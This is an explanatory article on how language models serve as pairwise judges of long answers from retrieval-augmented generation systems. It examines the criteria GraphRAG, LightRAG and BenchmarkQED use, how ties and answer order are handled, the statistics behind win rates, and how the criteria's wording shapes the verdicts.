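# Language models as pairwise judges of long answers: comprehensiveness, diversity, empowerment and overall quality

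## Why long answers are compared without an answer key

In pairwise judging, a language model acts as the judge. It reads a question and long answers from two systems, then picks the better answer, usually making a separate choice for each of several criteria. A system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Researchers use this method mostly when nobody has written a correct answer to compare against. Since 2024, much of the work on answering questions about large document collections has used the same criteria of comprehensiveness, diversity and empowerment. Researchers soon added a verdict on overall quality.

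### Questions about a whole collection

The systems being compared use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and its training data did not include a company's internal files. In RAG, a program therefore searches the collection for text that seems relevant and passes it to the model with the question. The most common form is vector RAG, which many papers call naive RAG. The program splits the documents into passages and converts each passage, as well as the question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

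Vector RAG searches for passages that resemble the question. This works well for a local question, which one or a few such passages can answer. Microsoft Research's *BenchmarkQED* (June 2025), a toolkit for testing RAG systems, gives the example "Why are junior doctors in South Korea striking in February 2024?" A global question concerns the collection as a whole, so the search has little to match. Jonathan Larson and Steven Truitt showed this in *GraphRAG* (2024), the Microsoft Research blog post that introduced Microsoft's own system. They took thousands of articles published by Russian and Ukrainian news outlets in June 2023 and asked, "What are the top 5 themes in the data?" Vector RAG listed urban quality of life, a meeting between Vladimir Putin and the president of the United Arab Emirates, an investment ranking of Russian regions, the state of the Russian economy, and the meaning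 of life, but not the war. Larson and Truitt suspected that the search had picked up passages containing the word "theme".

Graph-based RAG prepares the collection in advance. In GraphRAG, described by Edge, Trinh and colleagues in *From Local to Global* (2024), a language model extracts the entities (people, places, organisations) in every passage and the relations between them. An algorithm divides the resulting graph into communities of closely connected entities, and the model summarises each community. To answer a question, the model drafts partial answers from batches of these summaries, discards the useless drafts and merges the rest.

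For the same month of news, GraphRAG listed military conflict, political and governmental bodies, infrastructure and the environment, "Community Analysis and Threat Assessment", and health and humanitarian emergencies. This list is clearly better, but it is much harder to say whether it is correct, because a global question can have plainly bad answers and still have more than one good answer. The fourth theme describes the summaries inside the system more than the news. Another reader could just as reasonably divide the articles by region, or split the war into several themes and leave out the environment.

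### What a reference answer can settle

Scoring is easy where questions have short, definite answers. Sahinoglu, Kazangirler and colleagues (2026), in *SpectRAG*, score such questions in the two usual ways. They first put the system's answer and the reference answer into lower case and strip out articles and punctuation. Exact match is then 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words. Write $T(\hat a)$ for the words of the system's answer and $T(a^*)$ for the words of the reference, counting repeats. Then

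$$P = \frac{|T(\hat a)\cap T(a^*)|}{|T(\hat a)|}, \qquad R = \frac{|T(\hat a)\cap T(a^*)|}{|T(a^*)|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall, $R$, is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer.

Exact match and F1 are poor measures of long answers. Suppose the reference is the single word "yes" and a system replies with 300 words that include it once. Exact match is 0. Recall is 1 and precision is 1/300, so F1 is less than 0.01, however good the answer is. A longer reference would help only in part, because word overlap also penalises paraphrase. For that reason, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adds a second score, for which GPT-5 compares each answer with the references and awards 0, 0.5 or 1. GPT-5's scores were systematically higher than F1, but the set-ups ranked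 in the same order. A language model can therefore allow for paraphrase, but this method still needs a reference.

Somebody would have to write that reference for a global question. Edge and colleagues used two collections, one of podcast transcripts with roughly 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and one of news articles with roughly 1.7 million, and they liken each to about ten novels. Even if an expert read an entire collection and wrote a model answer, that answer would reflect one person's choice of themes, and a system that chose different themes would lose marks.

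Experts could instead grade the answers without a reference, but the workload grows fast. Edge and colleagues compared six set-ups: four versions of GraphRAG, vector RAG, and a method that summarises the source texts without a graph. Six set-ups make 15 pairs, so with 125 questions on each of two collections, experts would have to read 3,750 pairs of long answers. Judging each pair on four criteria would take 15,000 verdicts, and repeating verdicts to check their consistency would add more.

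Edge and colleagues said they used a model as the judge because their system had multiple stages, they wanted to compare many conditions, and they had no gold-standard answers. They also cited earlier studies in which model assessments had compared well with human ones. In *LightRAG*, Guo, Xia and colleagues (2024) introduced a cheaper graph-based system that soon became a standard rival. They similarly argued that ground truth is hard to define for questions with "complex high-level semantics".

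A judge comparing two answers needs only the question and the answers themselves. It does not have to know the collection or score each answer out of ten, because it only picks the one that shows more of some quality. The result is therefore purely relative. A win does not show that the answer is good, which Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) list in *PathRAG* as a limitation of their own evaluation. It also does not show that the answer is true. Larson and Truitt had separately checked faithfulness to the sources, using a tool called SelfCheckGPT, and found GraphRAG about level with vector RAG. The full GraphRAG paper by Edge and colleagues contains no such check, though they suggest comparing fabrication rates as a future improvement.

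### Three criteria and a control

An early version of the criteria appeared in Larson and Truitt's post of February 2024. A model picked a winner on each of comprehensiveness, diversity, and "human enfranchisement", which meant supplying supporting source material or other context. The full paper renamed the third criterion empowerment and redefined it as how well the answer helps a reader understand the topic and make informed judgments.

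Edge and colleagues chose comprehensiveness, diversity and empowerment because they thought these qualities desirable for sensemaking, by which they mean the continuing effort to understand connections among people, places and events well enough to anticipate what comes next and act on it. They derived the criteria from the system's purpose, not from a survey of readers, and they list validating them with end users as future work.

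Edge and colleagues added a fourth criterion, directness, as a control. It measures how specifically and clearly an answer addresses the question. An answer that covers every aspect from several angles will tend to be less direct, so they did not expect any system to win on all four criteria, and used directness to test whether the verdicts made sense. Consistent with this expectation, vector RAG lost heavily on comprehensiveness and diversity but beat every other method on directness. This is some evidence that the judge responded to the definitions rather than favouring one system throughout, but it is fairly weak, because a judge that rated longer answers as more comprehensive and shorter ones as more direct would also have passed the test.

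Guo and colleagues kept the three target criteria but replaced directness with an overall winner, which the judge chooses by combining its verdicts on those three. The headline result therefore rests on criteria that could be expected to favor a long, wide-ranging answer, without the one criterion on which such an answer could be expected to lose. In the example they print, the judge's explanation describes GraphRAG's answer as "more direct and systematic", but LightRAG's answer still wins overall because of its comprehensiveness, diversity and empowerment.

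Microsoft's BenchmarkQED instead uses relevance as its fourth criterion, meaning whether the answer addresses what the question specifically asks. Breadth counts less against relevance than against directness, so one system can more easily win on all four criteria, a result Edge and colleagues had not expected. Microsoft Research compared LazyGraphRAG, one of its later systems, with a vector RAG that could read up to a million tokens at once. LazyGraphRAG had the higher win rate on all four criteria in every class of question, and every lead was statistically significant except the one on relevance for one kind of local question.

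### Five users, five tasks, five questions

The rubric also needed suitable questions. Questions in existing benchmarks such as HotpotQA are mostly about particular facts. A model can derive questions from the documents, but Edge and colleagues objected that these can target details that only someone who already knew the texts would ask about. They wanted questions that a person would ask with a rough idea of what the collection holds and a reason to consult it.

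The researchers gave a language model a short description of each collection and asked it to invent five potential users, five tasks for each user, and five questions for each task, making 125 questions per collection. They instructed the model that every question should require an understanding of the entire collection.

The podcast collection consists of conversations between Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and other technology leaders. One user the model invented for it is a technology journalist whose task is to understand how these leaders view policy and regulation. The journalist asks, "How do guests perceive the impact of privacy laws on technology development?" For the news collection, the model invented an educator who teaches about health and wellness and asks, "Are there examples of health articles that contradict each other, and if so, why?" Neither question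 has an agreed answer, but a few of the users' other questions nearly do. For example, the journalist also asks which episodes deal primarily with technology policy, and a patient reader could list them.

Guo and colleagues applied the same 125-question scheme to four collections from UltraDomain, a benchmark drawn from 428 college textbooks: agriculture, computer science, law, and a mixture of literary, biographical and philosophical texts. Their one change was to give the question-writing model the text of the collection, whereas Edge and colleagues gave theirs only a short description. This weakens the safeguard against questions that reflect inside knowledge of the text.

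### The rubric in current use

Later papers have reused these four collections, the 125 questions and the criteria together, with some changes. For PathRAG, Chen and colleagues cited the absence of ground truth answers and kept comprehensiveness and diversity, but replaced empowerment and the overall verdict with logicality, relevance and coherence. *TagRAG* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses all four of LightRAG's criteria, generates 125 questions for each of the same collections, and averages the verdicts of three judge models from different companies.

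Papers that test both short and long answers now tend to evaluate them differently. *NGM-RAG* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies exact match and F1 to 1,000 questions from two benchmarks with known answers, and uses the pairwise judge only for two UltraDomain collections. The paper still lists directness as a criterion, but its results table has no row for it. In November 2026, Sahinoglu and colleagues compared their system with vector RAG and LightRAG on the usual four criteria, using 20 questions per collection. They argue that when open-ended questions have no reference answers, only preference can be measured. They say a system may find more of the right evidence without winning more of the judge's comparisons, or the reverse, so they report preference separately from scores against known answers.

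Without an answer key, a judge's preference needs other evidence to support it. One check is whether the criteria measure what they name, so that a win on diversity reflects a wider range of perspectives and not just a longer answer. Another is whether the verdict stays the same if the two answers swap places, the judge runs again, or a different model does the judging. Because the criteria are supposed to describe what helps a reader, it is also important to check whether human readers would choose the same answer.

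## How a comparison is run, from prompt to win rate

Before running a comparison, researchers must decide how many criteria the judge applies at once, whether to allow ties, which answer to show first, and how often to repeat each comparison. GraphRAG, LightRAG and Microsoft's BenchmarkQED differ on nearly all of these points, and the differences can change the win rate for the same answers.

### GraphRAG: one criterion per call

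In the GraphRAG evaluation, each call to the judge covers one question, one pair of answers and one criterion. Edge and colleagues tell the model that it is grading answers from two different people, define the criterion, and then give it the question, Answer 1 and Answer 2. The judge gives a short explanation and scores the pair 1 or 2 for the better answer, or 0 if the two are "fundamentally similar and the differences are immaterial".

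The judge gives the number for its choice before the explanation. Since a language model writes its reply in order, the explanation can justify the choice but cannot have guided it. The sample reply in the prompt also reads "Answer 1 is better because", an odd example for a judge that should have no preference between the two positions.

A model can give different replies to the same prompt, so Edge and colleagues ran every comparison five times, producing 75,000 verdicts in total. For each verdict, the winner scored 100 and the loser 0, or both scored 50 in a tie. They averaged the five scores for each question, then averaged those results across questions.

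On the podcast collection, the version of GraphRAG that reads only the broadest community summaries scored 71.92 against vector RAG for comprehensiveness. If a win is worth one point and a tie half a point, that is 449.5 points out of 625, so the judge declared at least one tie. The paper does not mention swapping the order of the answers, and it does not name the judge separately from the GPT-4 model used in the rest of the experiment.

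Edge and colleagues then checked which differences were larger than chance would explain. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test because the scores did not follow a normal distribution. The test ranks the per-question gaps between the two systems by size and measures whether the large gaps favour one system too consistently to be luck.

With 15 pairs of methods to test on each criterion, chance has fifteen opportunities to produce a "significant" result. The Holm-Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the systems were really equal.)

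The correction can change whether a close result counts as significant. On the podcasts, two versions of GraphRAG scored 52.24 and 47.76 for comprehensiveness; they differ only in how detailed their summaries are. The test statistic corresponds to an uncorrected p-value of about 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Because this was the eighth smallest of the fifteen p-values, the correction multiplies it by eight, giving 0.389, well above the threshold.

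### LightRAG: four verdicts in one reply

Guo and colleagues use a single prompt for all the judgments. It defines comprehensiveness, diversity and empowerment in one sentence each, then gives the question and both answers. The judge names a winner on each criterion and explains its choice, then names an overall winner. It can answer only "Answer 1" or "Answer 2", so it cannot declare a tie.

The model writes its overall verdict after the other three, which may influence it. Asking for all four verdicts in one call reduces the number of calls for one pass through LightRAG's comparisons with four rivals on four collections from 8,000 to 2,000.

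The released evaluation script reads the questions from one file and the two systems' answers from two others, matches questions and answers by their position in the lists, and writes one request per question for GPT-4o-mini. It then uploads the requests to OpenAI's batch service, but it doesn't collect the replies or calculate a win rate.

The script always presents the answers from the first file as Answer 1. Guo and colleagues say that they alternated the placement of the answers, but not whether they did this by rerunning the script with the files swapped or in some other way. They also do not say what they did when swapping the answers changed the verdict. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also LightRAG's default model for its own operations, including writing the answers.

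Guo and colleagues also do not report how many verdicts each published percentage is based on. With 125 questions and no ties, judging each pair of answers once can produce only multiples of 0.8%, and judging each pair once in each order can produce only multiples of 0.4%. Vector RAG's overall win rate on the legal collection was 17.46%, which is not a multiple of either. Some comparisons may have been repeated, or some replies lost.

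The LightRAG paper reports no significance test, although it describes LightRAG as "significantly surpassing GraphRAG" on the three largest collections. LightRAG's win rates for overall quality there were 56.38%, 54.02% and 54.30%. If each of 125 questions gives one verdict, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 4.5 percentage points. All three rates are within 1.5 standard errors of 50%, so each lead could easily be chance. LightRAG's lead on diversity is much less likely to be chance, since it won 80.35% of those comparisons on the agriculture collection.

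### BenchmarkQED: each order equally often

For BenchmarkQED, Microsoft Research returned to judging one criterion per call and allowing ties, and replaced the directness criterion with relevance. The toolkit also counterbalances the order of the answers by putting each one first in half of the trials.

Microsoft's *AutoE* (2025), a worked example published with the toolkit, compares vector RAG with GraphRAG and LazyGraphRAG on 100 questions about health news. GPT-4.1 judges each pair four times on each of four criteria, for a total of 3,200 verdicts. The number of trials must be even so that each answer appears first equally often. The example sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to 0. It tests the differences at a significance level of 0.05, with p-values corrected for the number of tests. In its announcement of the toolkit, Microsoft Research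 used six trials and 200 questions.

Counterbalancing protects the ranking from a judge's position bias, but the final figure does not show that the judge was unreliable. If a judge always chose the answer it read first, each system would win two of the four trials, and the result would look like a tie.

According to Microsoft's *Pairwise Scoring Configuration*, users can change the number of trials from the default of four and supply their own criteria and prompts. A paper that reports using BenchmarkQED therefore also has to state its settings.

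Microsoft's *Welcome to BenchmarkQED* advises users to begin with a self-comparison, in which the judge compares two sets of answers from the same system. The win rate should be about 0.5, with no significant difference between the sets. The guide also tells users to read the judge's explanations and look for systematic errors, which is sensible because a judge that chose at random would also pass the self-comparison.

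| Design choice | GraphRAG | LightRAG | BenchmarkQED example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria per call | One | Three, then an overall winner | One |
| Fourth verdict | Directness | Overall winner | Relevance |
| Ties | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Order of answers | No swapping mentioned | Alternated; details not given | Each order in half of the trials |
| Verdicts per question and criterion | Five | Not reported | Four |
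| Judge model | GPT-4, not named separately as judge | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 |
| Statistical test | Wilcoxon signed-rank with Holm-Bonferroni correction | None reported | Significance test with corrected p-values |

### From verdicts to a percentage

Jain, Cui and Chen (2025), in *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval*, give the usual formula for a win rate. For a system $A$ with $w_A$ wins and $t_A$ ties in $n$ comparisons,

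$$W_A = \frac{w_A + 0.5\,t_A}{n}.$$

GraphRAG's scores of 100, 50 and 0 follow the same rule on a different scale, as do BenchmarkQED's scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. When only two systems are compared, their win rates add up to 100%.

In an example from Edge and colleagues, the judge compares GraphRAG with vector RAG five times on one question. GraphRAG wins twice, vector RAG wins once, and they tie twice. GraphRAG's win rate on this question is (2 + 0.5 × 2) / 5, or 60%.

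A later check used a single label per question, decided by majority vote over the five verdicts. With two wins, one loss and two ties, neither system had the three verdicts needed for a majority, so the label was a tie, which counts as 50%. Ignoring the ties would give two wins out of three, or 67%.

Now suppose that a judge compares systems A and B on four questions, five times each:

| Question | A wins | Ties | B wins | A's win rate |
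|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 20% |
| All | 8 | 6 | 6 | 55% |

The 55% in the last row is (8 + 0.5 × 6) / 20. Other ways of handling the six ties give other figures:

| Treatment of ties | Result for A |
|---|---|
| Count each tie as half a win | 55% |
| Report ties separately | 40% wins, 30% ties, 30% losses |
| Leave ties out | 57% |
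| Take a majority vote on each question, then count ties as half | 50% |
| Forbid ties | Between 40% and 70% |

If researchers forbid ties, the judge has to pick a winner in the six undecided comparisons. A's win rate would be 70% if it won all six and 40% if it won none. An even split would return it to 55%, but the judge has no particular reason to split them evenly. If it picks the longer answer whenever it finds no real difference, and A writes longer answers, A's win rate will be 70%.

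Ties can be very common. After the majority vote, Edge and colleagues had a winner in only 33% of their comparisons on comprehensiveness and 39% on diversity. They counted the rest as ties, including split votes. That is not very surprising, because 10 of the 15 pairs compared two versions of GraphRAG, or one version with the similar method that summarises the source texts without a graph. Still, LightRAG's prompt would have forced the judge to pick a winner every time, and the published percentage would not show that most of the choices were close.

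A tie can also occur when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. Jain and colleagues showed GPT-4.1-Nano each pair in both orders and combined the two verdicts into one winner or a tie. If the judge picks one answer in the first order and the other after the swap, there is no consistent winner. This adds half a win to each side, just as when the judge rates the answers equal in both orders. Reporting ties separately would help a little, but a reader would need the verdicts for each order to tell the two cases apart.

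### How the prompts travel

Many later papers reuse an existing prompt. *Less is More* (2025), which is about removing noise from knowledge graphs, follows LightRAG's prompt almost word for word. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025) shortens it slightly, and *LeanRAG* (2025) prints it beside a prompt for scoring one answer at a time. *Demo* (2025), a paper on answering medical questions about long COVID, adapts the longer definitions from the GraphRAG paper and adds relevance as a criterion.

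Some prompts also miscount their criteria. *Graph of Records* (2024) instructs the judge to use "four criteria" but names three. *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025) refers to "three criteria" in its prompt but lists four, because it adds directness to LightRAG's three. The prompt in *ArchRAG* (2025) contains the same error in the same words.

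A wrong number probably does little harm, since the judge can see the list. The reply form that Zhou and colleagues give the judge is a bigger problem, because it has spaces for comprehensiveness, diversity, empowerment and the overall winner but none for directness. The judge, GPT-4o, has to consider directness when it chooses the overall winner, but it never records a verdict on it.

This makes their "overall" a different measure from LightRAG's, although both papers use the same name. Including directness could plausibly help systems that give shorter answers. The overall win rates in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

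*Graph of Records* also deliberately instructs the judge not to let the order of the answers affect its judgment. This adds no calls, whereas order swapping doubles the number. However, comparing the verdicts from both orders shows whether the judge followed the instruction, which the instruction alone cannot do.

### What the percentage leaves out

A win rate measures how often the judge prefers one system's answers, not by how much. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, vector RAG beats GraphRAG on comprehensiveness in 30% of cases, and GraphRAG wins the other 70%. GraphRAG's win rate would be 70% whether vector RAG's losing answers each lacked one useful detail or missed half of the subject.

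Some evaluation tools do record the margin. Microsoft's *Grader* describes another pairwise tool, which scores an answer 1.0 if it is much better than its rival, 0.75 if it is slightly better and 0.5 if the two are equal. Suppose A is slightly better on six questions out of ten and much worse on the other four. A's win rate is 60%, but if a much worse answer scores 0, A's average graded score is (6 × 0.75 + 4 × 0) / 10, or 45%, and B comes out ahead. A weakness of the graded scale is that it depends on the judge using "slightly" and "much" consistently from one question to the next.

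Repeating a comparison does not show how much better the winning answer is. If A wins all five trials on a question, the judge is consistent, but the difference between the answers may be tiny. A score of 100 on that question means the judge chose A every time, but readers can easily mistake it for a large difference in quality.

A win rate also depends on the opponent. Jain and colleagues report a win rate of 0.879 on comprehensiveness for GraphRAG's global search, on narrow questions about computer science texts. That figure is an average over two opponents, OpenAI's vector search and GraphRAG's own local search. Replacing the weaker opponent with a stronger one would lower the average even if the global search's answers stayed the same.

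Two nearly equal win rates can differ in statistical significance. On the news articles, the version of GraphRAG with the broadest summaries scored 55.52 for comprehensiveness against summarisation without a graph, and Edge and colleagues found no significant difference (p = 0.17). On the podcasts, summarisation without a graph scored 55.04 for directness against the same version of GraphRAG, and the difference was significant (p < 0.001). The most likely explanation is that the judge declared a tie on most of the directness comparisons and gave nearly all of the rest to the same side, while the wins for comprehensiveness were split between the two methods.

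## What the wording of each criterion asks for

The judge's prompt defines what counts as a better answer. Edge and colleagues wrote a full definition of each criterion for GraphRAG's judge and gave a one-line summary of each in the body of their paper. Guo and colleagues used three of those summaries, word for word, as the complete definitions in LightRAG's prompt. For comprehensiveness, this shortened the definition from about 110 words to 16 and removed every instruction about what to penalise.

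| Criterion | One-line version | What the full definition adds |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | How much detail the answer gives to cover all aspects of the question | Leave out no important point; do not repeat things or include irrelevant ones |
| Diversity | How varied and rich the answer's perspectives and insights are | Offer different viewpoints and angles; use different sources and evidence |
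| Empowerment | How well the answer helps the reader understand the topic and make informed judgments | Do not mislead the reader or make fallacious assumptions; explain clearly, with reasoning and sources for the claims |
| Directness (not in LightRAG) | How specifically and clearly the answer addresses the question | Be concise; leave out whatever does not answer the question |

Definitions often change like this when researchers reuse them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) looks at three papers in which models judged the fluency of summaries from the same benchmark. The benchmark defined fluency as the quality of individual sentences. One paper kept that definition, another used its own, and the third gave none.

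A judge may not follow a criterion's definition even when the prompt includes it in full. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite experiments in which models often applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. But the full definition does at least specify that repetition is a fault.

### Comprehensiveness

Edge and colleagues illustrate comprehensiveness with a question about the benefits and drawbacks of nuclear energy. A comprehensive answer covers both, addressing aspects such as efficiency, environmental impact, safety and cost. An answer that gives only the benefits is incomplete, and one that repeats itself is redundant. To win, an answer should therefore make more of the points the question calls for, without padding.

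The one-line version mentions only "how much detail" the answer provides. Suppose two answers discuss the same four aspects of nuclear energy, but one repeats them all in a conclusion and adds a history of reactor design. Under the full definition, the longer answer should lose or at best tie. Under the short one, it could easily win because it contains more detail. Guo and colleagues describe the criterion in their paper as how "thoroughly" an answer addresses the question, but their prompt keeps the wording about detail.

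Neither version gives the judge a list of the important points. Since the judge has not been given the document collection, it can only compare each answer with the other and with its own general knowledge. If both answers miss the collection's main theme, the judge will probably not detect the omission. If one answer invents a theme, the judge may count it as extra coverage.

Other wordings focus more on what the question requires. In its first post on GraphRAG, Microsoft Research defined comprehensiveness as completeness within the question's implied context. Its later description for BenchmarkQED refers to "all relevant aspects of the question". *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025), which compares the two approaches on summarisation benchmarks, describes comprehensiveness as coverage of the details the query requires.

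With that last wording, the judge preferred vector RAG on comprehensiveness and GraphRAG's global search on diversity, whereas Edge and colleagues' judge had preferred GraphRAG on both. The wording may not be the reason, since the documents and questions also differed, and *RAG vs. GraphRAG* attributes the result to vector RAG's retrieval of finer-grained evidence. Still, a system that finds specific passages should have a better chance when judged on required details than on breadth.

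### Diversity

The full definition of diversity combines variety of content, viewpoint and sources. Microsoft Research's first post mentioned only "differing viewpoints or angles", which suited its collection of news from both Russian and Ukrainian outlets, where a diverse answer could report how each side described the same attack.

The example in the full definition is about content instead. In it, a diverse answer to "What are the causes and effects of climate change?" would mention greenhouse gas emissions, deforestation, natural disasters and biodiversity loss. Someone who accepts the mainstream scientific account would include all four in a complete answer, so the example would illustrate comprehensiveness just as well.

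The nuclear energy example has the same problem in reverse. An answer that gives only the benefits is "incomplete" under comprehensiveness, but it also fits the diversity criterion's description of a "biased" answer as one that presents only one perspective. Swapping the two examples would not make either definition much worse.

An answer can therefore win on diversity by listing more items, even if they all reflect one point of view. In an example from the LightRAG paper, the judge compares two lists of metrics for evaluating movie recommendation systems. It prefers LightRAG's list on diversity partly because it includes both mean squared error and root mean squared error. The second is just the square root of the first, so the two always rank systems in the same order. (The question printed above these answers is about normalising data, which neither answer discusses. It is probably a copying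 error.)

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge has to choose one interpretation when a rubric contains an ambiguous term. "Perspectives" could mean opposing opinions, academic disciplines or simply subtopics, and LightRAG's prompt does not define the word. Some questions also don't need several perspectives. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to documenting evaluations by language models, recommends checking whether criteria written for one setting still apply in another. Edge and colleagues wrote their criteria for making sense of a whole collection and tried them on podcasts and news, where people disagree about what events mean. Guo and colleagues applied them to textbooks, including some on computer science, where some questions have a standard answer.

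*How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025), a critique of evaluations in this field, replaces diversity with relevance to the question, because its judge scores each answer separately and diversity did not work well for a single answer. Diversity may have worked poorly because judges assess it largely by seeing which of two answers covers more.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is the only one of the four criteria whose full definition has no example. The definition starts with the reader's understanding and ability to make informed judgments "without being misled", then lists clear explanation, reasoning and sources as things for the judge to look at. Sources were already central to human enfranchisement, the predecessor of empowerment.

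With this wording, vector RAG beat the version of GraphRAG with the broadest summaries on empowerment, by about 57 to 43 on both collections, although it lost heavily to the same version on comprehensiveness. Edge and colleagues had a model analyse the judge's explanations, and it found that specific examples, quotes and citations were key to winning. Broad summaries tend to leave these out.

LightRAG's version of empowerment leaves out the reasoning, the sources and the warning about misleading the reader. The judge has to decide only whether the answer helps someone understand the topic and judge it well, which is close to deciding whether the answer is good. A longer answer may well seem more helpful, so this version overlaps heavily with comprehensiveness. An answer could also win on confident writing or neat headings, without better evidence for its claims.

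The name of the criterion can also skew the judgment. In another LightRAG example, the question is how Indigenous perspectives on ownership and collaboration influence corporate mergers in countries like Canada and Australia. The judge awards empowerment to LightRAG's answer partly because "it empowers corporations" by showing them the benefits of an inclusive approach. It also faults vector RAG's answer for putting less emphasis on moral and ethical implications. The definition concerns the reader, not corporations, and does not mention ethics. The judge seems to have used the everyday meaning of "empower" alongside the definition.

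Even the full definition may offer limited protection against misleading answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed (2026)* tested seven judge models on texts before and after small edits. The models generally detected when an edit made a claim broader, but largely missed when an edit made a claim more certain. Edits of the second kind, such as changing "may reduce costs" to "will reduce costs", can mislead a reader. A judge like this would tend to reward broad coverage and overlook overconfidence.

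### Directness

Edge and colleagues say that directness measures concision. They illustrate it with the question "What is the capital of France?" A direct answer is "Paris", while an indirect one would state that the capital is on the river Seine.

The wording of the directness criterion suits its role as a control, since the shorter of two relevant answers should usually win. But a short answer can win even if it is wrong. If the question is what the capital of France is, "Lyon" is as direct as "Paris", and a judge that did not know the capital would have no reason to prefer either.

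The full definitions of directness and comprehensiveness overlap, because under both, the judge should penalise irrelevant information. The one-line definition of directness in Zhou and colleagues' prompt does not mention irrelevance or concision. A long answer can still be specific and clear, so the short definition is a weaker control.

### An example from entertainment news

Edge and colleagues print one complete comparison, for the question "Which public figures are repeatedly mentioned across various entertainment articles?" GraphRAG's answer groups people under five headings: actors and directors, public figures in controversy, musicians and executives, athletes and coaches, and influencers and entrepreneurs. Vector RAG's answer names Taylor Swift, Travis Kelce, Britney Spears and Justin Timberlake, and briefly explains each.

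The judge, using the full definitions, gave these reasons:

| Criterion | Winner | How the number and range of people counted | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | GraphRAG | **A more detailed list of people from a wider range of sectors** | Examples of their contributions; controversies and their implications |
| Diversity | GraphRAG | **A wide range of people from different sectors** | Data sources for each person, while vector RAG relies heavily on one source |
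| Empowerment | GraphRAG | **An overview of people across various sectors** | Clear structure; specific examples; references for each claim |
| Directness | Vector RAG | GraphRAG's details about people in different sectors get in the way of the answer | Names specific people immediately and explains briefly |

GraphRAG wins on all three target criteria largely because it names more people from more sectors. Each time, the judge also criticises vector RAG for covering fewer people, so the three verdicts mostly reflect the same advantage.

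The longer list may not have been an advantage. The question was who is *repeatedly* mentioned, but the judge did not account for how often the articles mention anyone, and had no articles to check. If Swift, Kelce, Spears and Timberlake dominated the coverage, a list of those four could be better than a long list that included people mentioned only once.

When judging directness, the judge wrote that much of GraphRAG's detail "does not directly answer the question" as concisely and specifically as vector RAG did. When judging comprehensiveness, it counted the same kind of detail in GraphRAG's favour, even though the full definition rules out irrelevant information. In this case, the longer wording did not have the effect that Edge and colleagues presumably wanted.

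References were the main separate reason for GraphRAG's wins, and they counted under both diversity and empowerment. The judge is given only the reference numbers, which point to "Reports" (community summaries) in GraphRAG's answers and to "Sources" (passages from the articles) in vector RAG's. Several summaries can draw on the same article, so a longer list of references does not necessarily mean more independent evidence.

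One published example cannot show how common this overlap is, but other research gives reason to expect it. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) found that models, including GPT-4, confused criteria that their prompts defined separately.

### An overall winner without weights

In LightRAG's prompt, Guo and colleagues tell the judge to choose an overall winner "based on these three categories". They describe overall quality as the answer's "cumulative performance" across the three criteria, but do not say how much each one should count. For TagRAG, Tao and colleagues define overall quality for their judges only as "Which answer is better overall?", without mentioning the other criteria.

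This makes no difference when one answer wins everything. Suppose instead that answer A wins on comprehensiveness and empowerment, and answer B wins on diversity. Let the weights $w_C$, $w_D$ and $w_E$ add up to 1. If each win for A counts as +1 and each win for B as −1, A's lead is

$$w_C - w_D + w_E = 1 - 2w_D.$$

A wins overall if diversity has less than half of the total weight, as it does when the criteria are weighted equally, and B wins if it has more. A reader who mainly wants a range of views might reasonably choose B, and LightRAG's prompt does not rule that out.

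In Chen and colleagues' NGM-RAG paper, LightRAG's answer to an agriculture question won on diversity, while NGM-RAG's won on comprehensiveness, empowerment, directness and overall quality. They conclude that LightRAG's answers are valuable for exploring several perspectives and NGM-RAG's are better for precise, practical advice. By that description, the better answer depends on what the reader needs, but the overall verdict allows only one winner.

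In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent value completion" for cases where the rubric does not determine a winner but the judge picks one anyway, without stating the trade-off it made. To study this separately from reading comprehension, they gave six open-weight models the exact result for a pair of answers on each of five criteria. The models had to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and to reply that the result was undetermined if each answer was better on something. The instructions banned inventing weights or taking a majority vote.

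Every model handled all the clear wins and exact ties correctly. On the 1,345 conflicts, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the answers. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer both times, and it was always the one that had won more criteria.

A judge using LightRAG's prompt has to pick an overall winner, and it could do so by majority vote across the three criteria without breaking any rule. But a majority vote gives breadth a large advantage. If an answer wins both comprehensiveness and diversity because of the same long list of topics, it has two of the three votes, and empowerment cannot change the result.

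An even number of criteria can also split evenly between the two answers. When this happened, none of Pan and colleagues' models chose the same answer in both orders, and whenever they named a winner, it was the answer shown first. LightRAG's three forced choices always produce a majority, but the four criteria in Zhou and colleagues' prompt can split two against two, and the order of the answers might then decide the overall winner.

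These models were fairly small and had reasoning turned off. When Pan and colleagues tested models with reasoning on, they found only 2 violations in 9,720 judgments of conflicting results. Better reasoning helps a judge follow a rule only if the prompt states it. GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, read the actual answers without instructions about trade-offs and failed to state its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

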